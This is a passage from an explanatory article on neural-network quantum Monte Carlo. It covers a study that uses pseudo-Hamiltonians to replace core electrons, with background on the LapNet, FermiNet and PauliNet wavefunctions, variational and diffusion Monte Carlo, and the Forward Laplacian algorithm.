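# Neural-network quantum Monte Carlo with pseudo-Hamiltonians: a faster route to accurate quantum chemistry

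## What was reported in August 2026, and the chemistry behind it

Quantum chemistry uses the laws of quantum mechanics to calculate how molecules behave. It centers on the wavefunction, a function of the positions of all the electrons in a molecule that determines every property of the molecule. Neural-network quantum Monte Carlo (NNQMC) is one way to find the wavefunction. It represents the wavefunction with a neural network and samples electron positions at random to estimate the energy and improve the network. The method gives very accurate energies, but it needs so much computation that it has mostly been limited to small molecules.

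In August 2026 the press reported that a Chinese and Japanese team had greatly reduced the computation such calculations need. Its members work at ByteDance Seed (the AI research division of the company that developed TikTok), Peking University, the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) and the Institute of Science Tokyo. *Empowering Neural Network-based Quantum Monte Carlo with Local Pseudopotentials* (Fu, Fujimaru and colleagues, 2025) reports a reduction of more than tenfold in general and more than twentyfold for iron-sulfur clusters, small groups of metal and sulfur atoms found in many enzymes. The method replaces the inner electrons of the heavier atoms with a simplified operator, the pseudo-Hamiltonian. The largest molecule the team treated has 268 electrons, and the network had to model only 148 of them.

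The tenfold speedup is relative to other NNQMC runs that used the same kind of network, either with every electron included or with the usual substitute for the inner electrons. The paper does not compare the method's speed with that of the approximate methods chemists use every day, which remain far faster.

### What kind of AI this is

LapNet, the neural network in these calculations, uses the transformer architecture, as chatbots do, but it takes in the coordinates of electrons and outputs the value of a wavefunction. The word "quantum" refers to the physics under study, and the calculations don't use a quantum computer. The team ran its timing tests for sulfur on eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors, a model from 2017.

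NNQMC also differs from most machine learning in chemistry in where its training signal comes from. The review *Ab initio quantum chemistry with neural network wavefunctions* places three uses of machine learning on a chart of accuracy against computational efficiency: learned force fields at the fast end, density functional theory with a neural network inside it, and quantum Monte Carlo with a neural network as the wavefunction. Most such work learns from examples. Microsoft Research and the University of New England, for instance, improved density functional theory by training on large sets of reliable chemical data, as the University of New England's *Precision at Speed* describes. NNQMC's only input is the Schrödinger equation, and it generates its own data as it trains. The review therefore compares it to reinforcement learning by self-play, where a program improves at a game by playing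 against itself.

The network can be trained without knowing the right answer beforehand. The average energy calculated from any proposed wavefunction can never fall below the molecule's true lowest energy, so a lower average is closer to the true value. The computer samples electron positions, estimates the energy, changes the network's parameters to lower it, and repeats, 200,000 times by default in this work.

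The network learns from an equation, but the method also draws on other calculations in two ways. Fu and colleagues first pretrain each network briefly, for 1,000 steps by default, towards the solution of a simpler theory (Hartree-Fock, explained below). They also fitted the pseudo-Hamiltonian's parameters to reference calculations on atoms and small molecules, so part of the equation depends on other people's quantum chemistry.

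### From preprint to press report

Fu, Fujimaru and colleagues (2025) first posted the work in May 2025 as a preprint titled *Local Pseudopotential Unlocks the True Potential of Neural Network-based Quantum Monte Carlo*. A later version has the plainer "Empowering" title, a longer text and additional all-electron runs. Its abstract is also slightly more cautious, with "significantly improving" efficiency and scalability changed to "improving". The team's data and code deposits on Zenodo, dated 2026, use the new title, and the code is publicly available in the JaQMC package. Press reports name *Nature Computational Science* as the journal of publication.

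Those reports emphasize JAIST's role, particularly that of Tom Ichibha and the doctoral student Ryunosuke Fujimaru, and credit a newly developed technique called "Bayesian localization of pseudo Hamiltonian". That phrase does not appear in the preprint, which instead describes using Bayesian optimization, a way of searching for good settings in few trials, to tune the fit of the pseudo-Hamiltonian. Bachelet, Ceperley and Chiocchetti had proposed the pseudo-Hamiltonian for quantum Monte Carlo in 1989. The new steps in 2025 were combining it with neural networks and extending it to phosphorus, sulfur and chlorine.

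According to the paper's author statement, Weizhong Fu, Ruichen Li, Xiang Li and Weiluo Ren, on the ByteDance and Peking side, proposed and programmed the algorithms. Fu and Ren ran and analysed the simulations with Yuzhi Liu and Xuelan Wen. Fujimaru, Ichibha, Kenta Hongo and Ryo Maezono constructed the pseudopotentials, the general name for operators that stand in for inner electrons. Four of the twelve authors, including Fujimaru, share first authorship.

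Ren, *Recent Progress in Neural-Network-based Quantum Monte Carlo*, a set of workshop slides, already lists Ji Chen and Liwei Wang of Peking University as collaborators on neural-network wavefunctions. The Japanese authors are at two institutions but are more like one group. According to JAIST's *Hongo group* page, Maezono moved to the Institute of Science Tokyo in April 2025, and his group still works around Hongo's laboratory. The page also lists a 2023 paper by Ichibha on core potentials for the transition metals from that family of methods. The new work uses those potentials for its metal atoms.

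News accounts claimed more for the method than the paper did. They described large-scale materials and complex reactions that had been beyond supercomputers, with better catalysts and medicines to follow. Fu and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the 268-electron iron-sulfur cluster was previously beyond NNQMC. Other methods had already treated clusters of this type, as in a 2014 study by Sharma and colleagues. High-quality pseudo-Hamiltonians exist so far for ten elements, and the paper leaves solids to future work.

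### The equation and why it is hard

Everything in this field starts from the time-independent Schrödinger equation,

$$\hat{H}\psi = E\psi .$$

Here $\psi$ is the wavefunction, $E$ is the total energy and $\hat{H}$ is the Hamiltonian, the operator that gives the system's energy. The square of $\psi$ at a given set of electron positions is proportional to the probability of finding the electrons there. The equation has many solutions, each with its own energy. The one with the lowest energy is the ground state, which a molecule is normally in unless something has excited it. Most of these calculations look for the ground state.

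For a molecule whose nuclei stay fixed (the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, reasonable because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons), the Hamiltonian is

$$\hat{H} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \nabla_i^2 \;-\; \sum_{i,I}\frac{Z_I}{d_{iI}} \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}} \;+\; \sum_{I<J}\frac{Z_I Z_J}{d_{IJ}} .$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ number the electrons, and $I$ and $J$ number the nuclei, whose charges are $Z$. Each $d$ is the distance between the particles in its subscript. From left to right, the terms are the kinetic energy of the electrons, the attraction between electrons and nuclei, the repulsion between electrons, and the repulsion between nuclei. The Laplacian $\nabla_i^2$ adds up the second derivatives of the wavefunction with respect to the three coordinates of electron $i$. Much of the computation in NNQMC goes into the kinetic energy term.

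The fundamental difficulty comes from the third, the repulsion between electrons. Without it, the equation would separate into one three-dimensional problem for each electron, and a laptop could solve them all. Because electrons do repel each other, where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are, so $\psi$ has to be a function of every coordinate at once.

Storing the wavefunction as a table, with only ten grid points along each coordinate, would take a thousand entries for one electron, which has three coordinates. A single sulfur atom has 16 electrons and 48 coordinates, so its table would need $10^{48}$ entries. Each additional electron multiplies the size of the table by a thousand. This exponential growth makes an exact solution impossible for all but the smallest systems, and more efficient storage can reduce it but not eliminate it. Every practical method therefore uses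 a compact form of the wavefunction or avoids the wavefunction altogether. Quantum Monte Carlo replaces the full table with an average over a manageable number of electron arrangements, chosen at random with the right probabilities.

### The established methods

The oldest compact form in regular use is Hartree-Fock, which gives each electron its own orbital (a one-electron wavefunction) and accounts only for the average repulsion from the other electrons. It takes little computation and captures nearly all of the total energy, but it misses electron correlation, the way electrons avoid one another from moment to moment. For a sulfur atom, the missing part is about 0.6 hartree (the energy unit defined below) out of a total of about 398. This missing energy is several hundred times larger than the error a chemist can tolerate.

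Density functional theory (DFT) uses the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space, instead of the full wavefunction. Walter Kohn shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing it, and it is the field's main method. The exact rule linking density to energy is unknown, so every calculation relies on an approximate one. In MIT's *New computational chemistry techniques accelerate the prediction of molecules and materials*, the materials scientist Ju Li says DFT's accuracy "is not uniformly great".

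CCSD(T), a form of coupled-cluster theory, starts from Hartree-Fock and adds the effect of electrons moving into empty orbitals singly and in pairs, with an approximate correction for moves in threes. It is the usual standard of accuracy for ordinary molecules, but the amount of computation grows roughly as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by more than a hundred. It is also less reliable for strongly correlated systems, such as iron-sulfur clusters, in which several quite different arrangements of the electrons matter about equally.

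The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) suits those cases better. It places the orbitals in a line, writes the wavefunction as a chain of small arrays, and keeps only the strongest correlations between one part of the line and the rest. Fu and colleagues compare their results for the magnetism of an iron-sulfur cluster with both CCSD(T) and DMRG results. They also used CCSD(T) results to fit their pseudo-Hamiltonian, so any errors in those results can carry over to the new method.

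### Core and valence electrons

An atom's electrons occupy shells. Sulfur's 16 electrons are arranged as $1s^2\,2s^2\,2p^6\,3s^2\,3p^4$, where the superscripts count the electrons in each subshell. The ten in the first two shells are core electrons, which are close to the nucleus and tightly bound. The six in the third shell are valence electrons, which form bonds. Removing the innermost electron takes roughly 240 times as much energy as removing the outermost one, far more than an ordinary chemical reaction provides, so the core stays almost unchanged when sulfur reacts.

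That justifies treating six electrons and modelling the effect of the other ten. In the table from the earlier example, this step reduces sulfur from $10^{48}$ entries to $10^{18}$. The 268-electron cluster contains four iron and eight sulfur atoms, and the network leaves out ten electrons from each, or 120 in total. It includes all the electrons of carbon and hydrogen. A carbon atom has only two core electrons, so leaving them out would help much less.

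### Total energies, relative energies and chemical accuracy

Energies here are in hartrees (Ha), and small differences are in millihartrees (mHa). One hartree is twice the energy needed to remove the electron from a hydrogen atom. In kcal/mol, the unit more familiar to chemists, 1 mHa is about 0.63.

A Schrödinger calculation gives a total energy, relative to a state in which all the nuclei and electrons are infinitely far apart. Laboratories almost always measure differences between total energies, such as the ionization energy (between a neutral atom or molecule and its positive ion), the electron affinity (between the neutral form and its negative ion) and the atomization energy (between a molecule and its separate atoms). These differences are tiny compared with the totals. For a cluster with two iron atoms, Fu and colleagues calculated total energies of −467.8407 Ha and −467.8147 Ha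 in two different magnetic states. All the magnetic information is in the 26 mHa difference, which is less than one part in ten thousand of either total.

Chemists usually aim for an error of at most 1 kcal/mol (about 1.6 mHa) in relative energies, a convention called chemical accuracy. The convention has a practical basis, since at room temperature an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five. Even good reference methods can miss this target. For the ionization energy of sulfur, the paper cites 378.9 mHa from CCSD(T) and 380.7 mHa from experiment.

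The total energy of a sulfur atom is about −398 Ha with all 16 electrons included, but about −10 Ha with only the six valence electrons, because the valence-only calculation leaves out the energy that binds the core. The two energies come from different Hamiltonians, so comparing them directly is meaningless. In an energy difference, such as an atomization energy, the core's contribution very nearly cancels, so the valence-only result should agree with the all-electron result and with experiment.

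In all-electron calculations, where total energies can be hundreds of hartrees, a difference between two totals reaches chemical accuracy only if their errors are tiny or cancel to within 1.6 mHa. That is four parts in a million of a sulfur atom's total energy. Lower means better only for total energies computed with the same Hamiltonian, and improving both totals can still make their difference worse. Fu and colleagues therefore judge accuracy by comparing relative energies with experiment or with independent high-quality calculations.

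## How a neural network can stand for a wavefunction

A neural network can represent a wavefunction by taking any set of electron positions and returning a value of $\psi$ that depends on the network's adjustable parameters. The computer calculates $\psi$ whenever it needs a value, so it doesn't have to store a table of them. Physicists call a parametrized guess of this kind a trial wavefunction, or ansatz.

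An ordinary network is unsuitable, however, because electron wavefunctions must obey a symmetry rule. Much of the design work in this field goes into making networks obey this rule without losing flexibility.

### Why swapping two electrons must flip the sign

Electrons are identical apart from their spin, a property with two possible values, up and down. If two electrons with the same spin trade places, nothing measurable can change, so $\psi^2$ must stay the same. The wavefunction itself can then either stay the same or change sign. For electrons it changes sign:

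$$\psi(\ldots,\mathbf{r}_i,\ldots,\mathbf{r}_j,\ldots) = -\,\psi(\ldots,\mathbf{r}_j,\ldots,\mathbf{r}_i,\ldots).$$

This property is called antisymmetry. If both electrons are at the same point, the equation becomes $\psi=-\psi$, so $\psi$ is zero there. Two electrons with the same spin are therefore never found at the same point, and they cannot share an orbital either. This is the Pauli exclusion principle, and it is why electrons fill one shell after another instead of all occupying the lowest.

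The rule is especially important when a program searches for the lowest energy. The Schrödinger equation also has solutions that keep their sign when two electrons are swapped, and for any atom with more than two electrons, the lowest of these has less energy than the true ground state. In lithium, for example, it would put all three electrons in the innermost shell. Training an unconstrained network to lower the energy would push it toward that unphysical solution.

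The usual way to enforce antisymmetry is a determinant. For two electrons of like spin and two orbitals $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, it is

$$\varphi_1(\mathbf{r}_1)\,\varphi_2(\mathbf{r}_2) - \varphi_1(\mathbf{r}_2)\,\varphi_2(\mathbf{r}_1),$$

and exchanging $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ turns this expression into its negative. With $N$ electrons there are $N$ orbitals, and their values fill a square grid with a row for each orbital and a column for each electron. Swapping two electrons swaps two columns, which reverses the sign of the determinant. Hartree-Fock uses a single determinant of this type, a Slater determinant.

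### Orbitals that depend on every electron

Each orbital in a Slater determinant depends on the position of only one electron, so the determinant cannot describe how electrons of opposite spin avoid each other. Chemists can add more determinants, but the number they need rises exponentially with the size of the molecule. Quantum Monte Carlo has traditionally used two other corrections. The Jastrow factor $e^{J}$ multiplies the determinants by a function of the distances between particles. Backflow evaluates the orbitals at shifted electron positions, with each shift depending on where the electron's neighbours are.

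Pfau, Spencer and colleagues (2019), in *Ab-Initio Solution of the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation with Deep Neural Networks*, took this further with a network called FermiNet. They observed that a determinant changes sign whenever a swap of two electrons swaps two columns, and that this does not require each orbital to depend on a single electron. The entry for electron $j$ may depend on all the other electrons too, as long as the order in which they are listed makes no difference. FermiNet computes orbitals of this form,

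$$\varphi_i(\mathbf{r}_j;\{\text{all other electrons}\}),$$

and puts them into determinants in the usual way.

In theory, one determinant of such orbitals can represent any antisymmetric function, though the proof puts no limit on how large the network may have to be. In practice, a few determinants work better than one. For nitrogen and carbon monoxide, Pfau and colleagues found that the energy levelled off after a few tens of determinants. Conventional variational calculations on molecules of that size typically need tens of thousands, and still rarely match CCSD(T).

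### From FermiNet and PauliNet to LapNet

Researchers at DeepMind and Imperial College London posted FermiNet in September 2019. A Berlin group posted a rival network, PauliNet, the same month (Hermann, Schätzle and Noé, 2019, *Deep neural network solution of the electronic Schrödinger equation*). Both papers appeared in journals in 2020. An earlier network without Slater determinants did worse than plain Hartree-Fock for lithium hydride and the boron atom. FermiNet and PauliNet kept determinants and beat Hartree-Fock comfortably.

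PauliNet and FermiNet differ in how much physics their designers built in. PauliNet starts from Hartree-Fock orbitals, and its networks supply the Jastrow factor and the backflow. It also has the correct cusps built in, the kinks in $\psi$ where two charged particles meet. FermiNet has antisymmetry and decay at long distance built in, and it must learn most of the rest in training. Hermann and colleagues judged FermiNet somewhat more accurate, but found that it takes about a hundred times as much computation to run.

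FermiNet recovered at least 99.6% of the correlation energy (the part that Hartree-Fock misses) for every atom from lithium to neon, but about 97% for bicyclobutane, a molecule with 30 electrons. Pfau and colleagues suspected that the percentage fell because they had kept the network the same size for every system.

The next networks used attention, the mechanism in transformers that lets a model weigh every item in its input against every other. Psiformer, by von Glehn, Spencer and Pfau, did so first in this line. Li, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Laplacian*, then introduced LapNet, the network behind the new results. It computes $\psi$ in five steps:

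1. For each electron, the program takes the direction and distance to every nucleus, compresses long distances with a logarithm, and adds the spin.
2. A linear layer turns these numbers into two lists of features for each electron.
3. Four attention layers update both lists. The first list for an electron changes using that electron's data alone. The second also takes in a weighted sum over the features of all the electrons, with weights calculated from the first lists.
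4. A final layer converts each electron's second list into one number per orbital. An exponential factor then makes the orbital fade to zero far from the nuclei.
5. The orbital values fill 16 square grids. The program calculates their determinants, adds them up and multiplies the sum by a Jastrow factor.

In symbols,

$$\psi(\mathbf{x}) = e^{J(\mathbf{x})}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\det\!\big[\Phi^{k}(\mathbf{x})\big],$$

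where $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the positions and spins of all the electrons and $\Phi^k$ is the $k$-th grid. A weighted sum comes out the same in any order, and electrons of like spin all pass through identical layers. Swapping two of them therefore swaps two columns in every grid, as antisymmetry requires. The Jastrow factor here is simple, with two adjustable parameters, and its job is to produce the right cusp where electrons meet. Keeping the first list free of other electrons' data makes the second derivatives of $\psi$ cheaper to compute.

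Li and colleagues compared LapNet with its predecessors on 16 systems of 4 to 84 electrons, training each for 200,000 iterations. LapNet's total energies were lower than FermiNet's for every system and mostly within chemical accuracy of Psiformer's. The two large discrepancies with Psiformer were for naphthalene, where LapNet's energy was 3 mHa higher, and carbon tetrachloride, where it was 35 mHa lower. All runs for a given molecule used the same all-electron Hamiltonian, so a lower energy is a more accurate one.

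Results for relative energies are more mixed. LapNet reached chemical accuracy for 12 of 14 reaction barriers, but for only three of five ionization energies of metal atoms. For the weak attraction between pairs of molecules, its average deviation from CCSD(T) was a little over 2 mHa. Li and colleagues suggest that the network lacks the error cancellation that helps CCSD(T), whose errors in two related calculations tend to offset each other. The network's errors for two molecules can differ because its training does not force them to be equal.

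### Training on the energy

The rule that makes training possible is the variational principle, and its proof is short. Any trial wavefunction is a mixture of the exact antisymmetric solutions $\psi_k$, with energies $E_k$ and coefficients $c_k$. Its average energy is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k |c_k|^2 E_k}{\sum_k |c_k|^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of energies, none of which is below the ground-state energy $E_0$, so $E$ can't be below $E_0$ either. Because the weights are squared coefficients, a small error in the wavefunction causes a much smaller error in the energy. For example, if an excited state 0.3 Ha above the ground state has a coefficient a tenth as large as the ground state's, it makes up about 1% of the total weight and raises the energy by only about 3 mHa.

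Nobody knows the $c_k$ in advance, so variational Monte Carlo (VMC) calculates the same average from the local energy, which is the Hamiltonian applied to the wavefunction, divided by the wavefunction, at one set of electron positions:

$$E_L = \frac{\hat{H}\psi}{\psi}, \qquad E = \int p\,E_L\,d\mathbf{x} .$$

Here $p$ is $\psi^2$ divided by its integral over all possible electron arrangements, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The average energy is therefore the mean of the local energy over arrangements drawn with probability $p$. The statistical error of this mean shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples, however many electrons there are, so the method doesn't need the table with $10^{48}$ entries.

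The program draws the samples with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from some arrangement of the electrons and proposes a small random move. If $\psi^2$ is larger at the new positions, it accepts the move. If $\psi^2$ is smaller, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old, and otherwise leaves the electrons where they were. After many moves, the arrangements follow $p$. The algorithm uses only ratios of $\psi^2$, so the program doesn't need to calculate the integral in the denominator of $p$, which would be infeasible.

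The program then needs to know how to change the parameters $\theta$. The gradient of the energy is

$$\nabla_\theta E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(E_L - E)\,\nabla_\theta \log|\psi|\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the samples. Moving against the gradient makes $|\psi|$ smaller where the local energy is above average and larger where it is below, so the electrons spend less time in the expensive arrangements. The formula contains no derivative of $E_L$ itself, because the effect of changes in $E_L$ averages to zero for any operator with the symmetry of a Hamiltonian. That saves a great deal of work, since $E_L$ already contains second derivatives.

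Pfau et al. and Li et al. write the gradient in this form. Fu et al. write $E - E_L$ inside the bracket, with a proportionality sign in front, so their expression points downhill, the way the parameters should move.

### The hydrogen atom by hand

Hydrogen has one electron, which makes it possible to follow the whole procedure on paper. As the trial wavefunction, take $\psi = e^{-ar}$, where $r$ is the distance from the nucleus and $a$ is the only parameter. Its Laplacian is $(a^2 - 2a/r)\,\psi$. Putting this into the Hamiltonian, with the attraction $-1/r$, gives the local energy

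$$E_L = -\frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{a-1}{r}.$$

The average of $1/r$ over $\psi^2$ is $a$, so the average energy is

$$E = -\frac{a^2}{2} + (a-1)\,a = \frac{a^2}{2} - a .$$

Its derivative is $a-1$. The sampling formula should give the same answer. Here $\log|\psi| = -ar$, whose derivative with respect to $a$ is $-r$, and the average of $r$ is $3/(2a)$. Therefore

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(E_L-E)(-r)\big] = -2(a-1)\Big(1 - a\cdot\frac{3}{2a}\Big) = a-1 .$$

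Suppose training starts at $a=0.8$. The gradient is $-0.2$, so $a$ should increase. If each step is half the size of the gradient, $a$ goes to 0.9 and then to 0.95, and the energy falls from $-0.48$ to $-0.495$ and then to $-0.49875$ Ha. The exact answer is $-0.5$ Ha, at $a=1$.

| $a$ | Average energy (Ha) | Gradient | Spread of the local energy (Ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.480 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
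| 0.9 | −0.495 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.480 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The last column is the standard deviation of $E_L$, which equals $a\,|a-1|$. At $a=0.8$, an average over 4,096 independent samples would still have a statistical error of 2.5 mHa, above the threshold for chemical accuracy. At $a=1$, the $1/r$ term disappears and the local energy is $-0.5$ Ha everywhere, so a single sample would give the exact energy.

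Likewise, for any molecule, an exact solution satisfies $\hat{H}\psi = E\psi$, so its local energy is the same at every point. Real networks never reach an exact solution, but the noise falls as they improve, and a wide spread of local energies is a sign of a poor wavefunction. Trouble tends to start at the nucleus. In the hydrogen formula, the local energy goes to infinity there if $a$ is even slightly wrong, because the kinetic energy no longer cancels the attraction.

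### The settings in the new work

Fu and colleagues used the same settings for all the calculations in their main text except those on iron-sulfur clusters.

| Setting | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Determinants | 16 | Number of orbital grids that the network fills |
| Layers | 4 | Rounds of attention, each mixing features from all the electrons |
| Attention heads | 4 | Separate sets of attention weights within each layer |
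| Hidden width | 256 | Size of the small networks that process each electron's features |
| Iterations | 200,000 | Number of times the program updates the parameters |
| Sampling moves | 30 | Random moves of the electrons between updates |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 | Size of the first updates; it falls to about a twentieth of this by the end |
| Optimizer | KFAC | Rule for turning the gradient into an update |

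KFAC stands for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Plain gradient descent treats all parameters alike, though a small change in one may alter $\psi$ drastically while a large change in another does almost nothing. Natural gradient descent improves on this by rescaling each step using a matrix that measures how strongly the parameters affect the probability distribution $p$. With a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries, so KFAC approximates it by ignoring the links between layers and replacing each layer's block with a product of two much smaller matrices. In tests on small atoms and molecules, Pfau and colleagues found KFAC clearly better than Adam, a standard optimizer in machine learning.

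The brief Hartree-Fock pretraining gives the network sensible orbitals to start from. Li and colleagues warn that Hartree-Fock can be unreliable when the electronic structure is complicated, as in transition metals, and that long pretraining may then give the network a bad starting point. They used at least 5,000 pretraining steps, while the new work uses 1,000 by default.

For most molecules, Li and colleagues processed 4,096 electron arrangements per iteration. At that rate, 200,000 iterations require calculating about 800 million local energies for one molecule.

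### Diffusion Monte Carlo

VMC can do no better than the best wavefunction its network can represent, and often training stops short of that. Diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC) starts from the trained wavefunction and filters out part of the remaining error. It applies an operator that shrinks each component of the mixture at a rate set by its energy:

$$e^{-\tau(\hat{H}-E_T)}\,\psi = \sum_k c_k\, e^{-\tau(E_k-E_T)}\,\psi_k .$$

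The program adjusts the offset $E_T$ to keep it close to the ground-state energy. As $\tau$ grows, the ground state remains and the excited states decay exponentially. If an excited state lies 0.2 Ha above the ground state, the ratio of its coefficient to the ground state's falls below 1% of its starting value by $\tau=25$. Physicists call $\tau$ imaginary time because replacing time with an imaginary number in the time-dependent Schrödinger equation produces this operator.

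The same replacement makes the equation look like one for diffusing particles, which a computer can simulate. Each simulated particle, or "walker", is one arrangement of all the electrons. In *Towards the ground state of molecules via diffusion Monte Carlo* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the walkers take random steps, which represent the kinetic energy, and carry weights that grow in regions of low energy and shrink in regions of high energy. The program splits a walker in two when its weight becomes too large and merges walkers whose weights become too small.

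A population of walkers can represent only positive quantities, but an antisymmetric wavefunction is positive in some regions and negative in others. Without a constraint, the walkers drift towards an unphysical solution that has the same sign everywhere, and the wanted signal is lost in noise. This is called the fermion sign problem. VMC avoids it by sampling from $\psi^2$, which is never negative. *Enhancing Neural-Network Variational Monte Carlo through Basis Transformation* (2026) notes that VMC's accuracy depends on how expressive the trial wavefunction is and how well the optimization works.

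DMC's usual remedy is the fixed-node approximation. The nodes are the places where $\psi$ is zero, and they divide the space of electron positions into regions of constant sign. The program takes the nodes from the trial wavefunction, forbids walkers to cross them, and finds the lowest energy under that restriction. This energy is exact if the nodes are exact, but otherwise it is too high, and further simulation cannot remove the error. The finite length of the time steps adds another error, though Ren and colleagues found it negligible in their test on cyclobutadiene. *Quantum mechanical dataset of 836k neutral closed shell molecules* (2024) does not count this time-step error and describes the fixed-node error as the only one in DMC.

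The Jastrow factor is always positive, so only the determinants can move the nodes. This is why flexible orbitals matter so much for DMC. Ren and colleagues found that training gets the nodes roughly right early on. For a beryllium atom, they deliberately used a network too small to reach chemical accuracy by VMC, even after 500,000 iterations. Starting from the same network after only 10,000 iterations, DMC brought the energy to within 1 mHa of the exact value. For benzene, DMC with a three-layer network gave a slightly lower energy than VMC with a four-layer one, using a tenth of the computation.

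DMC improves the energy less when the network is already accurate. Wilson, Gao and colleagues (2021) had earlier applied DMC to FermiNet for the atoms from beryllium to neon in *Simulations of state-of-the-art fermionic neural network wave functions with diffusion Monte Carlo*, and Ren and colleagues describe the gains there as minor. Lower total energies also do not always make energy differences more accurate. As a nitrogen molecule is pulled apart, the error in the shape of the energy curve was 3.5 mHa with VMC and 3.3 mHa with DMC.

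In the new work, Fu and colleagues report a DMC energy for the four-iron cluster that is 47 mHa below the VMC result, a difference of about thirty times chemical accuracy. The VMC total energy was therefore still off by at least that much after 500,000 iterations.

### No labelled data, but a fresh run for each molecule

A network trained on molecular structures labelled with energies from an established method predicts the energy of a new molecule almost at once. Its accuracy depends on the quality of the labels and on how closely the new molecule resembles those in the training set.

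FermiNet and LapNet need no labels. For an all-electron calculation, the user supplies only the positions and charges of the nuclei and the number of electrons of each spin. The approach is therefore useful for molecules that have no reliable labels because the established methods disagree or fail.

Each training run produces a wavefunction for only one molecule with its nuclei in one position. In the basic form of the method, moving an atom requires a new run. Calculating an ionization energy takes two runs, one for the neutral species and one for the ion, and an energy curve takes a run for every bond length. Some groups are developing networks that transfer between molecules, but Fu and colleagues trained a separate wavefunction for each system, so every energy in their comparisons required a full run.

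## Why these calculations were slow, and why the usual remedy did not help

Most of the computation in an all-electron training step goes into the kinetic energy, which requires second derivatives of the network's output with respect to every coordinate of every electron. The potential energy takes little time because it depends only on the distances between particles. Core electrons add to the computation, but the standard way of removing them requires new computation.

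### The Laplacian of a network

Programs usually work with $\ln|\psi|$ instead of $\psi$. The values of $\psi$ range over many orders of magnitude, and *DeepQMC* (2023), which describes an open-source package for neural wavefunctions, warns that this can make the arithmetic unstable. In terms of the logarithm, the kinetic part of the local energy is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left[\frac{\partial^2 \ln|\psi|}{\partial x_k^2}+\left(\frac{\partial \ln|\psi|}{\partial x_k}\right)^2\right],$$

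where $k$ runs over all the electron coordinates, three for each electron.

The first derivatives are quick to compute. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, gets the derivatives with respect to all the inputs from one forward and one backward pass through the network. The second derivatives can't be computed as quickly. FermiNet and its early successors computed the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, by differentiating the backward pass again for each coordinate. A sulfur atom has 48 coordinates, so its Hessian has 2,304 entries. The program used only the 48 diagonal entries, which add up to the Laplacian.

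In 2023 Li and colleagues introduced the Forward Laplacian, which avoids the Hessian. (The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.) A network is a long series of simple operations, and for each intermediate number the algorithm keeps the value, the gradient with respect to the electron coordinates, and the Laplacian. If an operation $F$ combines the numbers $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ into $v$, the chain rule gives

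$$\nabla v=\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}\nabla u_i,\qquad \Delta v=\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}\,\Delta u_i+\sum_{i,l}\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_l}\,\nabla u_i\cdot\nabla u_l .$$

The right-hand sides contain only quantities from earlier operations. One forward pass therefore delivers the Laplacian of the output.

A function of two variables is enough to show the procedure. Take $u=xy$ and $f=u^2$ at the point $x=1$, $y=2$.

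| Quantity | Value | Gradient | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $y$ | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $u=xy$ | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| $f=u^2$ | 4 | (8, 4) | 10 |

The Laplacian of $u$ is zero because the only nonzero second derivative of a product is the mixed one, and it multiplies $\nabla x\cdot\nabla y=0$. The last step squares $u$, so its first derivative is $2u=4$ and its second is 2. The gradient is therefore $4\times(2,1)$, and the Laplacian is $4\times0+2\times(2^2+1^2)=10$. Differentiating $f=x^2y^2$ directly also gives $2y^2+2x^2=8+2=10$. If $f$ were a wavefunction, the kinetic part of its local energy at this point would be $-\tfrac12\times 10/4=-1.25$.

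The algorithm is exact. By Li and colleagues' count of multiplications, it takes about half as much work as the Hessian route, which carries derivatives for every coordinate both forwards and backwards through the network. Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation*, later timed both on a small five-layer network and also found a factor of about two. They showed that the Forward Laplacian is a special case of a more general method. An older forward scheme carries a separate second derivative for each of $D$ coordinates, which makes $2D+1$ vectors at every operation. Carrying only the sum of the second derivatives reduces this to $D+2$, or from 97 vectors to 50 for a sulfur atom.

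Wavefunction networks speed up by more than a factor of two because many of the derivatives are zero. In the early layers, a feature often depends on only one electron, so the program can skip its derivatives with respect to all the others. The Hessian method can't skip them, because the quantities in its backward pass depend on every electron. LapNet's single-electron features keep more of these derivatives at zero than the features in earlier networks did.

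Li and colleagues measured the gain on hydrocarbon chains. The Forward Laplacian made Psiformer 2.6 times as fast for one C₂H₄ unit, which has 16 electrons, and 5.9 times as fast for ten units. Also switching from Psiformer to LapNet raised the speed-up for ten units to more than 20-fold. The largest molecule previously studied with such networks was the benzene dimer, which has 84 electrons. Training on it had taken over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and LapNet reduced this to 1,800 hours.

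Scherbela, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate Ab-initio Neural-network Solutions to Large-Scale Electronic Structure Problems* why the cost still rises steeply with the number of electrons $n$. A determinant has $n^2$ entries, and in a neural wavefunction each entry depends on all $3n$ coordinates. The gradients of the entries therefore contain on the order of $n^3$ numbers, and propagating them through the determinant takes on the order of $n^4$ operations. Conventional VMC needs about $n^3$, because each of its orbital values depends on only one electron. Leaving electrons out of a neural calculation should therefore save a great deal of computation.

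### What the core electrons add

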